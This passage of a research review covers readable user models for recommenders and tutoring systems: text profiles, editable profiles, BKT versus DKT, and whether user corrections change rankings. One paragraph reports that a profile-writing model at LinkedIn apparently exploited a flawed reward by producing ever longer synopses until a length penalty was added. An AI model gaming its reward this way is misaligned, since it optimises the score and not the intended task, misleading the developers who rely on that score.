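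Popularity accounts for most of the readable model's success. Without it, a model with five statements scored 13% below BPR-SLIM on the top five recommendations. With popularity added, the model scored above BPR-SLIM, but so did popularity alone. Popularity alone scored 0.721, and adding the five statements raised the score only to 0.748. Balog and colleagues did not report results for BPR-SLIM with the same popularity term. Popularity, like question difficulty in tutoring, describes the items, so a system can use it with any kind of user model.

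### The price of a short list

The model with all its statements is still symbolic, and even without popularity it beat BPR-SLIM on both measures in the second test. Cutting it to five statements lowered its top-ten NDCG from 0.648 to 0.499, or from 0.670 to 0.643 with popularity included. Accuracy rose considerably between 5 and 15 statements and more slowly after that. At least with this little data per person, the model lost accuracy because the list was kept short enough to check, and using named statements did not by itself make it worse than the learned model.

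A service could show the user five statements from the user model but rank films with every statement in it, which Balog and colleagues call partial transparency. The hidden statements would then affect the ranking without the user being able to read them.

Text profiles are under the same pressure to grow. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained at LinkedIn to write a synopsis of each member from their profile and job searches. The researchers rewarded it when a second model could use the synopsis to predict which jobs the member would apply for. Without a length limit, the synopses grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early, then added a penalty that held the length at about 150 tokens. They think the model was exploiting a flawed reward, since a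 longer text is more likely to contain something that raises the score. Some of the extra text may also have been informative. Either way, a developer who trains profiles for accuracy can't expect them to stay short without a limit.

### Wrong descriptions that still predict

The 122 participants checked the statements about themselves before judging any recommendations. Each statement came with an example, such as *The Princess Bride* for films tagged "action". People accepted the full statement, with or without its example, in 57% of 417 single-tag cases and 34% of 143 two-tag cases. In 150 of the 181 cases where they rejected a single-tag statement, they still agreed with what it implied about the example film, which means the system had their opinion of the film right but had generalised from it wrongly.

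Balog and colleagues then replaced the rejected statements with the next-best candidates and rescored the recommendations. The top-ten NDCG rose from 0.643 to 0.645 with popularity included and fell from 0.499 to 0.484 without it. Neither change was statistically significant.

So many corrections may have made so little difference for several reasons. Nobody had checked the replacement statements, and if people would have accepted them only as often as the originals, many were also wrong. Rejecting a statement removed it without recording the opposite preference, and confirming one gave it no extra weight. A false description can also predict ratings well. The system chose "likes action films" because it fitted the person's ratings, and the tag may have stood in for something that no tag names, such as a taste for light-hearted adventure.

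*SciNUP* (2025) cites a similar result for music, where listeners' views of how well a text profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well it worked for recommendation. A developer who selects profiles by accuracy alone may therefore choose descriptions that users consider wrong.

### People with little history

Readable models are most likely to be competitive when there is little behaviour to learn from. Sanner and colleagues asked 153 people to describe the films they liked in a short paragraph, which took a median of 67 seconds, and then to name five films they liked, which took 174 seconds. Each person later rated 40 films. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM language model ranked films by the probability it gave each title as a continuation of the person's description or list. The table gives NDCG over the top ten for 20 films drawn at random for each person,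 and for all the test films the person had not seen.

| Method | Information about the user | Random films | Unseen films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Popularity | None | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| BPR-SLIM | Five films | 0.617 | 0.577 |
| Matrix factorisation | Five films | 0.644 | 0.573 |
| Language model | Five films | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Language model | Written description | 0.650 | 0.571 |

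The margins of error are around 0.03 to 0.04, so the methods other than random order are hard to distinguish. Sanner and colleagues could therefore use a readable description with no measurable loss of accuracy, and people took less than half as long to provide it. Adding a description of what the person disliked did not improve the results.

The experiment dates from 2023. Language models have become much stronger since then, and the learned methods have also improved. Five films is also very little for the learned methods to learn from. Zhou and colleagues, summarizing later work, write that most text-profile recommenders have been about as accurate as existing systems and may have an advantage with new users.

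Popularity is a hard baseline to beat for new users as well, because it pools many people's choices and so remains stable when little is known about one of them. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which ranking by popularity had a top-ten hit rate of 0.268, compared with 0.008 for a system that reordered films with a language model. Part of the gap arose because the language model could choose only from a biased subset of the films.

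### Embeddings with separate meanings

Some researchers use disentanglement, which keeps the embedding but tries to give each of its numbers a single meaning, such as an interest in one genre. The usual method adds a penalty during training that discourages the numbers from overlapping in what they represent. This penalty competes with fitting the data, and researchers in other fields have reported that it lowers accuracy.

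Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues looked for this trade-off in five recommenders on four datasets in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025). They trained classifiers to predict, from a user's embedding, which categories of item the user favoured. Disentanglement is scored from 0 to 1 and is high if each number in the embedding helps to identify only one category. The table shows four of the models on two of the datasets. MultiVAE, β-VAE and MacridVAE are neural networks, and the last two have a penalty meant to separate the numbers in the embedding.

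| Model | CDs: NDCG, top 10 | CDs: disentanglement | Children's books: NDCG, top 10 | Children's books: disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureSVD (matrix factorisation) | 0.029 | 0.264 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| MultiVAE | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.343 | 0.138 |
| β-VAE | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.300 | 0.105 |
| MacridVAE | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.376 | 0.159 |

Dervishaj and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and accuracy in their study. The most disentangled model was the least accurate on CDs but the most accurate on children's books. β-VAE was both less accurate and less disentangled than MultiVAE on all four datasets, so its penalty seems to have reduced accuracy without making the embedding any easier to read.

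This is evidence against a general trade-off, but only among models that nobody could read. No disentanglement score in the comparison reached 0.3, so the study can't show how much accuracy a model would lose if every number had a clear meaning. Dervishaj and colleagues found that more disentangled embeddings scored higher on two measures of interpretability, but those measures use the same classifiers as the disentanglement scores, which probably makes some of the agreement automatic. The disentanglement scores are also hard to reproduce. An earlier study reported 0.75 for β-VAE on film ratings, but Dervishaj and colleagues got less than 0.2.

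### Text profiles at large services

In 2026 several large companies published results for text profiles on their own services. The closest to a direct measurement of the loss comes from Spotify, where a language model writes profiles for millions of listeners from summaries of what they play. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) converted each profile into 120 numbers, the same length as Spotify's usual behavioural embedding, and trained the same ranking model on each of the two kinds of input. They also fine-tuned a language model to rank search results, varying the information it received about the user.

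| Information about the user | Future tracks: NDCG, top 10 | Search: gain in NDCG over no user information |
|---|---|---|
| Text profile | 0.912 | 0.9% |
| Behavioural embedding | 0.932 | 1.7% |
| Both | 0.941 | 2.2% |

The text profile's NDCG is about 2% lower than the embedding's, but the text profile loses nearly half of the gain that the embedding adds to the ranking model. The second figure is a better measure of the accuracy lost by replacing the embedding, because it excludes what the ranking model could achieve without knowing anything about the user. It is also less certain. When Fazelnia and colleagues repeated the search test on a different period, the text and the embedding each gave inconsistent gains on their own, and only the combination reliably helped.

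The text and the embedding come from the same listening behaviour, but the language model that writes the text adds general knowledge about music. Fazelnia and colleagues expect the text's advantage to shrink if developers build more of this knowledge into embeddings. Only about 30% of users got better predictions than with the behavioural embedding alone.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which Google added short text descriptions of users' interests to the recommender of a video service with billions of users. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Most of the gain in watch time that users found satisfying came from occasional users, which fits the evidence that text helps most when there is little history.

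The existing recommender kept running throughout, so the experiment measured what text adds to a learned model, not what a service would lose by relying on text alone. Some of the gain came from new topics the language model suggested rather than from descriptions of what the person already liked.

Wang and colleagues also surveyed thousands of users. Over 80% said that a generated label matched the videos it summarized very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on that topic. An accurate summary of what someone watched can be a poor guide to what they want, as with the interests that Meta's users rejected.

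### What a description leaves out

Fazelnia and colleagues compared each listener's five nearest neighbours by text profile with the five nearest by behavioural embedding, and only 17.5% were the same. People who listen alike often have profiles that read quite differently. This would help explain why adding the embedding improves predictions, though it doesn't prove that the text is missing anything useful.

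Descriptions also miss small differences. In *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) at the cable and streaming company Comcast compared two ways of summarising the viewing of 10,000 people. One averaged the embeddings of the programmes' descriptions, and the other embedded a summary written by a language model. The average worked better for people who returned to programmes they had watched before, while the written summary worked better for the 1,761 people who later watched only new things. This is probably because "enjoys crime dramas" covers a new crime drama well but doesn't record which series the person is halfway through.

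The written summaries also led the system to favour popular programmes and recommend from a smaller part of the catalogue. Sabouri and colleagues left out recommenders that learn from patterns across users' behaviour, so their results show when the summaries outperform an average of programme descriptions, but not when they outperform a full learned model.

Readable user models also handle exact quantities poorly. LinkedIn tried giving a language model everything about a post and its possible reader as text, including counts such as likes. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that this system looked promising on recorded data but never beat the existing one with live users. Its replacement handles popularity separately and uses embeddings to represent relationships in the network.

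A stored description can also be out of date. Google's system writes a new one in the background for the user's next visit, so it can miss a sudden interest. Users' complaints included outdated interests and interests inferred from sporadic viewing. Spotify regenerated profiles after three and seven days and found them stable, but the listening data had hardly changed. The company has not yet tested how well profiles follow a change in taste.

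One remedy is to give the predictor some raw history as well. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with each person's ten latest interactions. This restores recent context but lets the predictor bypass the readable profile.

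## Whether users and teachers find and fix mistakes

Participants in Balog and colleagues' study rejected many of the statements about their film tastes, but they were asked to check each one. Outside a study, users have to open the profile unprompted, recognise which entry is wrong and replace it with a better one.

### How many people look

The best field evidence comes from the film site MovieLens. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,775 of its active users a page with three editable texts describing what they had enjoyed recently, what they had enjoyed over the years and what they disliked. For eight weeks, a prominent button on the home page linked to this page, and a pop-up announced it at the first login. In that time, 216 users (12%) edited the text, 96 of them more than once.

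The other 1,559 seem to include everyone who made no edit, though the study treats them all as people who read the summary and left it alone. Opening the page was voluntary, so the share who looked could be anywhere above 12%. The users were also unusually keen, as each had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2024. A commercial service would probably see a lower figure among its ordinary customers.

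Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, interviewed 19 people, mostly students and technology workers, about the recommenders they used. Few had explored the existing settings. Three didn't expect the settings to help, two had trouble finding them and one didn't know they existed. Some tried to correct their user models by changing the data instead. Nine tried to train the system through their behaviour, for example by deliberately engaging with some videos, and four avoided interacting with certain content so as to leave no trace.

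The same 19 people then tried a mock-up, styled after TikTok, with sliders for how much each type of data should count. They rated their control at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for their current services. The mock-up had no working recommender, so this rating measures how much they liked the idea. Some said that knowing the controls existed would make them trust a platform more, even if they never used them. That trust may be reasonable if the controls are good, but a company could also earn it with controls that do very little.

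### What people recognise as wrong

The MovieLens users who edited their summaries pruned over half of the generated sentences about long-term dislikes, but kept nearly two-thirds of those about long-term likes. Sun and colleagues counted a sentence as pruned if it was less than 60% similar in meaning to the edited version, by an automatic measure. Users often reworded the descriptions of their recent interests.

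According to one summary, the user didn't favour films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, and the user deleted the first two names. In another, the system inferred a dislike of strong female characters "such as Sarah Michelle Gellar", which the user replaced with a remark that reality TV is garbage. The second edit removed a false statement and added a preference the system had missed, so the pruning figures don't measure only errors.

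Few of the faults arose in writing the summaries. Three researchers checked 100 sets of summaries against the groups of film tags behind them and found that 98% matched. But a summary could describe the data correctly and still misdescribe the person. One user explained that they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards, so some of the ratings were for films someone else had chosen. Others complained that the system drew very specific conclusions from a few films. Low ratings are probably a particularly poor basis for such conclusions, because people mostly watch films they expect to like, and a film they dislike has many features besides the one they disliked.

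So users can recognise errors that an engineer with full access to the ratings would miss. It is harder to say how many errors they overlook, since a user who leaves a sentence alone may agree with it, may not have read it closely or may not care. Editing peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the summaries and the users' own views converging, but the novelty may also have worn off.

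The trial can't show whether the edits improved recommendations, because they influenced only the next version of the summary and didn't reach the recommender. People who edited later viewed, rated and re-rated more films than people who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. But the effects were small and users chose whether to edit, so the people who edited may just have been more interested in films that spring. If reading the summary did prompt some of the re-rating, the readable profile indirectly helped the learned model by improving its data.

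### When editing makes the results worse

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* reports a 2007 experiment on users' edits to their profiles in YourNews, a program built by Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues. For each section of the news, YourNews kept a profile of the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a person had opened, and ranked new articles by how well their words matched it. Users could remove a word with one click or add their own, and the ranking changed at once. In an earlier study by Waern, people had improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones. They saw the effect of an edit only when the next batch of news arrived, and Ahn and colleagues hoped that immediate feedback would help people learn from their mistakes.

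Ten graduate students in information science acted as analysts collecting articles for two reports, one on school security and one on food contamination. Each student used the editable profile for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other.

| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collected articles that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
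| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile. In the second session, over 90% of the highest-ranked articles were relevant when the profile was hidden. When it was editable, an average of 80% of the top 20 articles were relevant for school security and 63% for food contamination.

On school security, the students who edited most got the worst recommendations. One student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. For two students who changed nothing, 94% and 100% were relevant. Across the five students on this topic, each edit was associated with a loss of about four percentage points, or about two if the heaviest editor is excluded. On food contamination, the relation between edits and relevance was weak. Ahn and colleagues also estimate that removing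 a word did about four times as much harm as adding one. They chose the weighting that gave the best linear fit to five points per topic, which is too little data for a reliable estimate.

Students with poor recommendations also had more reason to edit, so part of the correlation may come from poor recommendations prompting edits. That can't explain the gap between the two versions of the program, since the researchers assigned the versions at random.

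A sensible edit can make recommendations worse, as an invented example shows. A user's profile gives "school" and "shooting" a weight of 6 each, "police" 4 and "budget" 3. A new article about a school shooting has weights of 2 each for "school" and "shooting". Another, about police funding, has 2 for "police" and 1 for "budget". YourNews measured similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of the two lists of weights divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. The school article scores 0.86 and the police article 0.50. The user has already read several reports of one shooting and removes "shooting" to avoid more of them. The school article's score falls to 0.54 and the police article's rises to 0.63, so the irrelevant article now ranks first.

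YourNews was poor at filtering out news that a student had already read, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students edited their profiles to push familiar stories down the list. Their measure counted repeated stories as relevant, so a student who got rid of them would have appeared to damage the profile. But students also covered fewer of the main events when they could edit, and a preference for fresh news doesn't explain that.

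The students nevertheless rated their overall experience at 3.9 out of 5 with the editable profile and 3.4 with the hidden one, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues think the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad. Studies that measure scrutability by asking people about it may therefore not show whether people's edits help. Guesmi and colleagues, for example, had 31 people rate whether an explanation let them give feedback on how well the system understood their preferences, but people can answer yes to that and still make the profile worse.

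Other results suggest that editing is more useful in some conditions than in others. *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007) tested another news system with an open profile and also advised caution. But Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched 15% better when they could see and change the words a search system had added to their queries. A later study by di Sciascio and Brusilovsky found that a search tool with user controls beat a simpler one when people used all of its controls. However, the tool with controls also drew on other users' behaviour, and people who use every control may be better searchers to begin with.

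The YourNews experiment is a hard test for the argument that users know best, because none of the students had a particular interest in either topic. They were editing a profile of an assignment, and had little more information about it than the program had. By contrast, a film account's owner who deletes "horror" from the profile after a guest's visit has information that the service lacks. The experiment is better evidence about people who adjust a profile by trial and error than about people who correct a definite mistake.

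### Students judging their own knowledge

Students may misjudge their own knowledge, but BKT makes it possible to work out how much a student's opinion is worth as evidence.

Suppose a tutor estimates a 0.40 probability that a student has mastered fractions. Suppose also that, when asked, 80% of students who have mastered the skill say they have, and so do 50% of those who haven't. A claim of mastery is then 1.6 times as likely from a student who has mastered the skill as from one who hasn't, and it raises the estimate to 0.52. A right answer, with the slip and guess rates used earlier, is 4.5 times as likely from a student who has mastered the skill and would raise the estimate to 0.75. If the student says they haven't mastered fractions, the estimate falls to 0.21, which is a larger change than a claim of mastery produces.

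If students who lack a skill claimed to have it as often as students who have it, the claim would not be evidence of skill and the tutor should ignore it. A developer can check this by testing students after they make claims. The calculation also assumes that claims and answers are independent evidence. A student who has memorised a procedure without understanding it may answer correctly and feel confident for the same reason, and a tutor that gives both full weight will overestimate what the student knows.

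When the student and the model disagree, the tutor can ask another question. After the student claims mastery, a right answer raises the estimate from 0.52 to 0.83 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.12, ignoring anything the student learns from the exercise. The claim has little effect on the final estimate. It is mainly useful for choosing which skill to test next, and even an unreliable claim can help with that.

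### Teachers with and without a mastery graph

One might expect teachers to get more from a readable model than students do, because teachers have seen many students and have no stake in appearing to know fractions. Khalid and colleagues compared BKT, DKT and PFA (which counts right and wrong answers), first with a computer making the teaching decisions and then with people making them.

They used simulated students, each with two skills that started at 0 and counted as mastered above 1.5. Two of the four exercises trained one skill each. The other two trained both skills, and one of these was easier than the other three exercises. Students learned from every attempt, and twice as much from a success as from a failure at the same level of ability. The best choice was usually the harder exercise that trained both skills. If the curve relating ability to success has a slope of 1, a beginner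 has only a 7% chance of getting this exercise right, but the expected gain is 0.78 points over the two skills, compared with 0.63 for the easier exercise on both skills and 0.46 for an exercise on a single skill.

Khalid and colleagues trained each model on 500 simulated students who did exercises at random, then used it to teach 1,000 more. At each step, the program chose the exercise with the largest expected learning gain according to the model. For BKT and PFA, it calculated this gain from the model's estimate of ability. DKT does not estimate ability, so the program used the expected change in DKT's forecasts for all four exercises.

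The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 teachers from a university research institute, who each taught nine students, three per model. The teachers chose the exercises and decided when to stop. The students were camels learning to travel in space, so that the teachers couldn't use knowledge of a real subject. The screen always showed the student's past answers, the skills each exercise trained and the model's forecasts, and with BKT and PFA it also showed a graph of estimated ability. The teachers didn't know which model they were using.

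| Result | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer: median exercises to mastery | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Computer: stopped before mastery | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Teachers: median exercises to mastery | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Teachers: median exercises before stopping | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Teachers: stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |

With the computer in charge, the readable models matched the best achievable result, and DKT was far behind. In most of its runs, DKT's forecasts of success never got high enough to end the lesson, so the researchers had to end it after 30 exercises. DKT predicted 71.9% of answers correctly, BKT 70.4% and PFA 81.0%, so DKT and BKT led to very different teaching despite having nearly the same accuracy.

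The simulation may have favoured the readable models somewhat. Its students never forgot anything, as BKT assumes, and their chance of success followed the same type of curve as in PFA. DKT's poor result also depends on the substitute for learning gain that the program had to use. A better rule for choosing exercises might have produced better results from the same forecasts.

When teachers made the decisions, DKT's disadvantage disappeared. Teachers needed half as many exercises as the computer had needed with DKT, and slightly more than it had needed with BKT and PFA. Students reached mastery a little sooner with DKT than with BKT, because teachers who had no graph more often chose the hard exercise that trained both skills. The evidence for this last difference is weak, because the *p*-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test even though the researchers had predicted the opposite result.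 A two-sided test would give about 0.09. Twelve teachers are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the graphs.

The teachers still preferred the readable models. They rated BKT and PFA about 60 out of 100 for usability and DKT about 50, and said they understood the readable models better. They took slightly longer over each decision with BKT and PFA, though the median times were all just under 7.5 seconds.

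Early stopping is the most worrying result for BKT. If every teacher finished every run, the percentages correspond to about six of 36 students stopped early with BKT, two with PFA and one with DKT. BKT's graph tended to be too optimistic, and Khalid and colleagues suggest that teachers may have trusted it too much. They also consider that the graphs overloaded the teachers or that the teachers misread them. None of these explanations fits all the results. Overload, for example, is hard to reconcile with the higher usability ratings.

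The experiment tests whether a readable estimate helps someone make decisions, not whether people can correct it. The teachers had no way to change the graph. They also had very little basis for disputing it, because everything they knew about a student came from answers that the model had already processed. In a real class, a teacher has seen the student's written work, knows who was ill last week and understands why fractions are hard. The experiment used camels to remove that knowledge, so that only the model would differ between conditions, but this also removed most of what would let a teacher notice a mistake. The participants were also university teachers, some with as little as six months' experience, so results might differ in schools.

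### Errors that affect every user

A teacher looking at one graph showing high mastery can't tell whether the model is wrong or the student is doing well, but comparing many students' estimates with their later results can show whether the model is wrong. Suppose a tutor gives each of 200 students a 95% probability of mastery, and a reliable test then finds that only 160 have mastered the skill. If the estimates were right, about 190 would have, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An auditor can check DKT's forecasts the same way, because the check needs only predictions and outcomes, so neither kind of model makes it much easier to discover that something is wrong.

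The cause of a mistake is easier to find in BKT than in DKT. Suppose developers fitted a single guess rate of 0.20 to a mixture of open and true-or-false questions, when the real rate for the true-or-false questions is 0.50. If a student starts at 0.40 and gets three true-or-false questions right, the tutor calculates a 98% probability of mastery, again leaving learning aside, when it should be 80%. An auditor who reads the parameters can see that 0.20 is too low for a true-or-false question and change that one number to correct the estimates for every student who answers such questions. With DKT, the auditor could find the pattern by comparing forecasts for the two types of question, but would have to retrain the network or adjust its output to remove it.

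Readable entries also let a developer combine the corrections of many users. If thousands of people delete the same interest, the rule that infers it is probably faulty. On MovieLens, 12% of users edited their summaries. At that rate, 120,000 people would make edits on a service with a million users, which is more than enough to find common mistakes, though most profiles would go unchecked. People who edit are unlikely to be typical, so a careful auditor would also ask a random sample of users. Guo and colleagues found, with only 393 reviewers, that the most common reason for rejecting an entry was viewing without personal interest. A developer could respond by giving less weight to viewing alone in every user's profile.

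That remedy would work equally well for a learned model. Hu and colleagues, for example, gave less weight to programmes that came on after an earlier one when nobody had touched the television. The readable entries help developers find which data to discount. They are less useful for auditing how the system treats people, because an auditor can read every text profile on a service and still not know what the neural network does with them. To find out, the auditor has to change an entry and compare the output before and after, or feed an invented history to a learned model and compare its output with and without a change to that history.

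## Whether a correction changes what the system does

Researchers have run before-and-after tests of this kind on several recommenders with text profiles. For one of them, UPR (User Profile Recommendation), two teams got conflicting results.

In UPR, a system by Ramos and colleagues, GPT-2 predicts a person's ratings from a short text profile. To write the profile, they find the five features, such as "comedy", that matter most in the person's reviews, and give a language model five reviews for each. GPT-2 receives only the profile and a film's title, with no viewing history or user embedding. All its information about the user comes through the profile, so one would expect edits to the profile to change the predicted ratings.

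In the original test, corrections changed the rankings. Ramos and colleagues took 200 people whose profiles expressed no preference for a given feature and had a language model add a liking for it. They then had UPR rank 100 items with the feature and 100 without. The feature's share of the top ten rose for every feature they tried. Zhou and colleagues put the increase at 20 percentage points for comedy and 35 for horror. Changing a like to a dislike reduced the share only slightly. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the average rating is 4 out of 5 and hardly any profile mentions a dislike.

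### Edits that raise every rating

Mamie and van den Bergh confirmed UPR's accuracy in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, published in September 2026. On Amazon film reviews, UPR's NDCG was 0.945, against 0.948 for matrix factorisation. They then wrote three short profiles for an imaginary viewer. In the original profile, the viewer liked romantic comedies. In the second, the viewer also liked action scenes and thrillers, and in the third, the viewer wanted crime and mystery instead. UPR used each profile to predict ratings for 110 romance, 110 action and 110 crime films.

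Replacing the romance profile with the crime profile raised the average forecast by 0.086 stars for crime films, 0.066 for action films and 0.059 for romance films. The differences between genres were not statistically significant. Crime films rose from 28% to 30% of the top 50, a gain of one film. The edit that added action raised the forecasts for all three genres by about 0.2 stars, and crime films gained slightly more than action films.

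An example shows why edits like these don't change rankings. Suppose a forecast is the sum of one number for the profile and one for the film. The romance film contributes 4.10 and the crime film 4.00. The romance profile contributes 0 and the crime profile 0.07, so switching from the romance profile to the crime profile raises both forecasts by 0.07, and the romance film still ranks first.

| | Romance film | Crime film |
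|---|---|---|
| Profile asking for romance | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| Profile asking for crime | 4.17 | 4.07 |

The romance film is 0.10 ahead in both rows. If the forecast is *a*(profile) + *b*(film), the gap between two films is *b*₁ − *b*₂ whatever the profile contains, so no edit to the profile can reorder them. Reordering requires a third term, an interaction, that depends on the combination of profile and film. If a film gained 0.08 for matching the profile and lost 0.08 for not matching it, the second row would become 4.09 for the romance film and 4.15 for the crime film, putting the crime film first.

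Mamie and van den Bergh measured this third term by having UPR score 24 films under 25 real profiles and dividing up the variance in its forecasts.

| Information about the film | Film | Profile | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

The profile therefore has a large effect on the forecasts, but mostly the same effect for every film. Variance is a squared quantity, so we take square roots to compare typical sizes. With titles alone, the interaction is about 0.3 times the typical difference between films, and with descriptions it is about 0.7 times. An interaction of that size could reorder many films with similar general scores, so UPR isn't strictly a sum of two offsets. But in the genre test, which used descriptions, the films that moved were not reliably the ones that matched the new profile.

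To find out where an edit gets lost, the researchers also changed GPT-2's internal values directly. They calculated the average difference between these values for crime and romance profiles and added it while the network was processing the profile. The probability of crime that a simple classifier assigned from the internal values rose from 6% to 100%, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. The classifier result was partly to be expected, because the added difference was the one it had been trained to detect. The ranking result is more informative because it suggests that GPT-2 can represent the genre of a profile without using it to choose between films.

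These results are hard to reconcile with the original test, because a uniform rise in ratings can't change a top ten. Ramos and colleagues edited real profiles and labelled films by the features that reviewers mentioned, whereas the later test used three invented profiles and identified genres from film descriptions. UPR may respond to some additions and not others. Even so, a user who changes a profile from romance to crime and gets one more crime film in the top 50 has little reason to edit the profile.

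### Learning ratings without learning choices

UPR's good accuracy scores came from a test that hardly required it to match films to people, because it only had to reorder films that each user had already chosen and rated. Mamie and van den Bergh also ran a harder test with 200 users. For each user, they mixed one film the user had liked with 99 the user had never rated. They then recorded how high each method ranked the liked film, with 1 for the top and 0.5 for chance.

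| Method | Trained to predict | NDCG, films the user had rated | Position of the liked film among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | – | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Ratings | 0.948 | 0.547 |
| UPR with titles | Ratings | 0.945 | 0.542 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Which films people choose | – | 0.806 |

With descriptions, UPR's result was 0.510, no better than chance. Ordinary matrix factorisation did about as badly, although it uses embeddings instead of text. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the problem comes from training a model to predict ratings, not from text profiles themselves.

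Their explanation is that every rating in the training data comes from someone who chose the film. Fans of crime films mostly rate crime films, and fans of romance mostly rate romance. If both groups give the films they choose about 4 stars, a model can predict most ratings from how generously the person rates and how good the film is. The data contains few ratings of crime films by romance fans, so the model has little opportunity to learn that the profile and the film should match.

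This seems broadly right, though people sometimes choose films they turn out to dislike, and a rating model can learn something from those. Neither study reports how well a model with only the two offsets would predict ratings, which would show how much the rest of the profile contributes. The harder test also favours methods that recommend popular films, since the liked films had about twice as many ratings in the training data as the others. But popularity can't account for the whole difference, because weighted matrix factorisation did much better than popularity alone.

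As a remedy, they propose training UPR to rank chosen films above others, but they haven't tried it. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead train the system's profile-processing component to predict the tags of the items a person chose.

### Asking for more and asking for less

Zhou and colleagues' SteerEval covers many more topics than the tests of UPR. They had a language model write profiles from people's film ratings, then added a sentence asking for more or less of one topic. The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", from a website where viewers report upsetting scenes. For each topic and each of ten users, the system ranked 50 films with the topic and 50 without it.

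They compared two ways of ranking the films. One used ratings that a language model predicted from the profile and each film's description, and the other used the similarity between the embeddings of the profile and the description. The table shows the change in AUC and the average movement it implies for films with the topic. With 50 films on each side, a change of 0.02 in AUC means these films moved by one place on average.

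| Ranking method | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | +0.048 (up 2.4 places) | −0.027 (down 1.3 places) |
| Embedding similarity | +0.064 (up 3.2 places) | +0.047 (up 2.4 places) |

With embeddings, asking for less of a topic had about three-quarters of the effect of asking for more. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning the topic is the cause. Suppose an embedding has one number for drama and one for horror. The user's profile and a drama both start at (1, 0), and a horror film with some drama is at (0.6, 0.8). The drama's cosine similarity to the profile is 1.00, and the horror film's is 0.60. The user then adds "does not want horror", and the profile moves to (1, 0.4) because the sentence is about horror. The horror film's similarity rises to 0.85, and the drama's falls to 0.93.

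The same problem affects document search when people ask for one thing but not another. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) turns the excluded part into a separate query and subtracts each document's similarity to that query from its score. In the example, the horror film has a similarity of 0.8 to the word "horror" and the drama has none. Subtracting half of that similarity leaves the horror film at 0.45, below its original score, and the drama at 0.93. Kim and colleagues found that removing more of the unwanted documents also meant losing some wanted ones. A recommender would also have to work out which parts of a profile express dislikes, which Zhou and colleagues expect to be difficult when people write freely.

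The language model handled "not" correctly for most topics, moving 76 of the 94 down the list when asked for less of them. But the average fall was 1.3 places in a list of 100, which most people wouldn't notice. Genres fell by 3.3 places and content warnings by only 0.8. For "the dog dies", the change was practically zero.

Much of the difficulty is that the model lacks information about which films the request applies to. Short film descriptions rarely mention, for example, what happens to a dog. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each description stating whether the topic applied, requests for less of a topic moved films with content warnings down by 8.6 places instead of 0.8. A service could therefore make corrections more effective by collecting better information about its films, without changing the user model. Balog and colleagues' weighted tags would have the same problem, because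 setting a tag's weight to −1 doesn't affect films that nobody has tagged.

Other details of the edit mattered less. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, presumably because the old text no longer contradicted the new request. When the request was for less of something, rewriting produced a fall of 1.9 places, compared with 1.3 for adding a sentence. Zhou and colleagues also found that side effects were small. The film the person actually watched next usually shifted by less than one place out of 50 relative to the films that should have moved with it. This is an advantage over editing an embedding by hand, which can push down unrelated films.

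The language model in these tests had 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024. A current one would probably have more information about individual films. It might also refuse fewer edits, since Zhou and colleagues had to drop 53 content warnings that the model often misread or refused to write about. They didn't test whether an edit keeps working as the person continues to use the service.

### Feedback buttons

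More evidence about how long corrections last comes from feedback buttons, which services offered long before they showed users text profiles. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers for Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four randomly assigned signals. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

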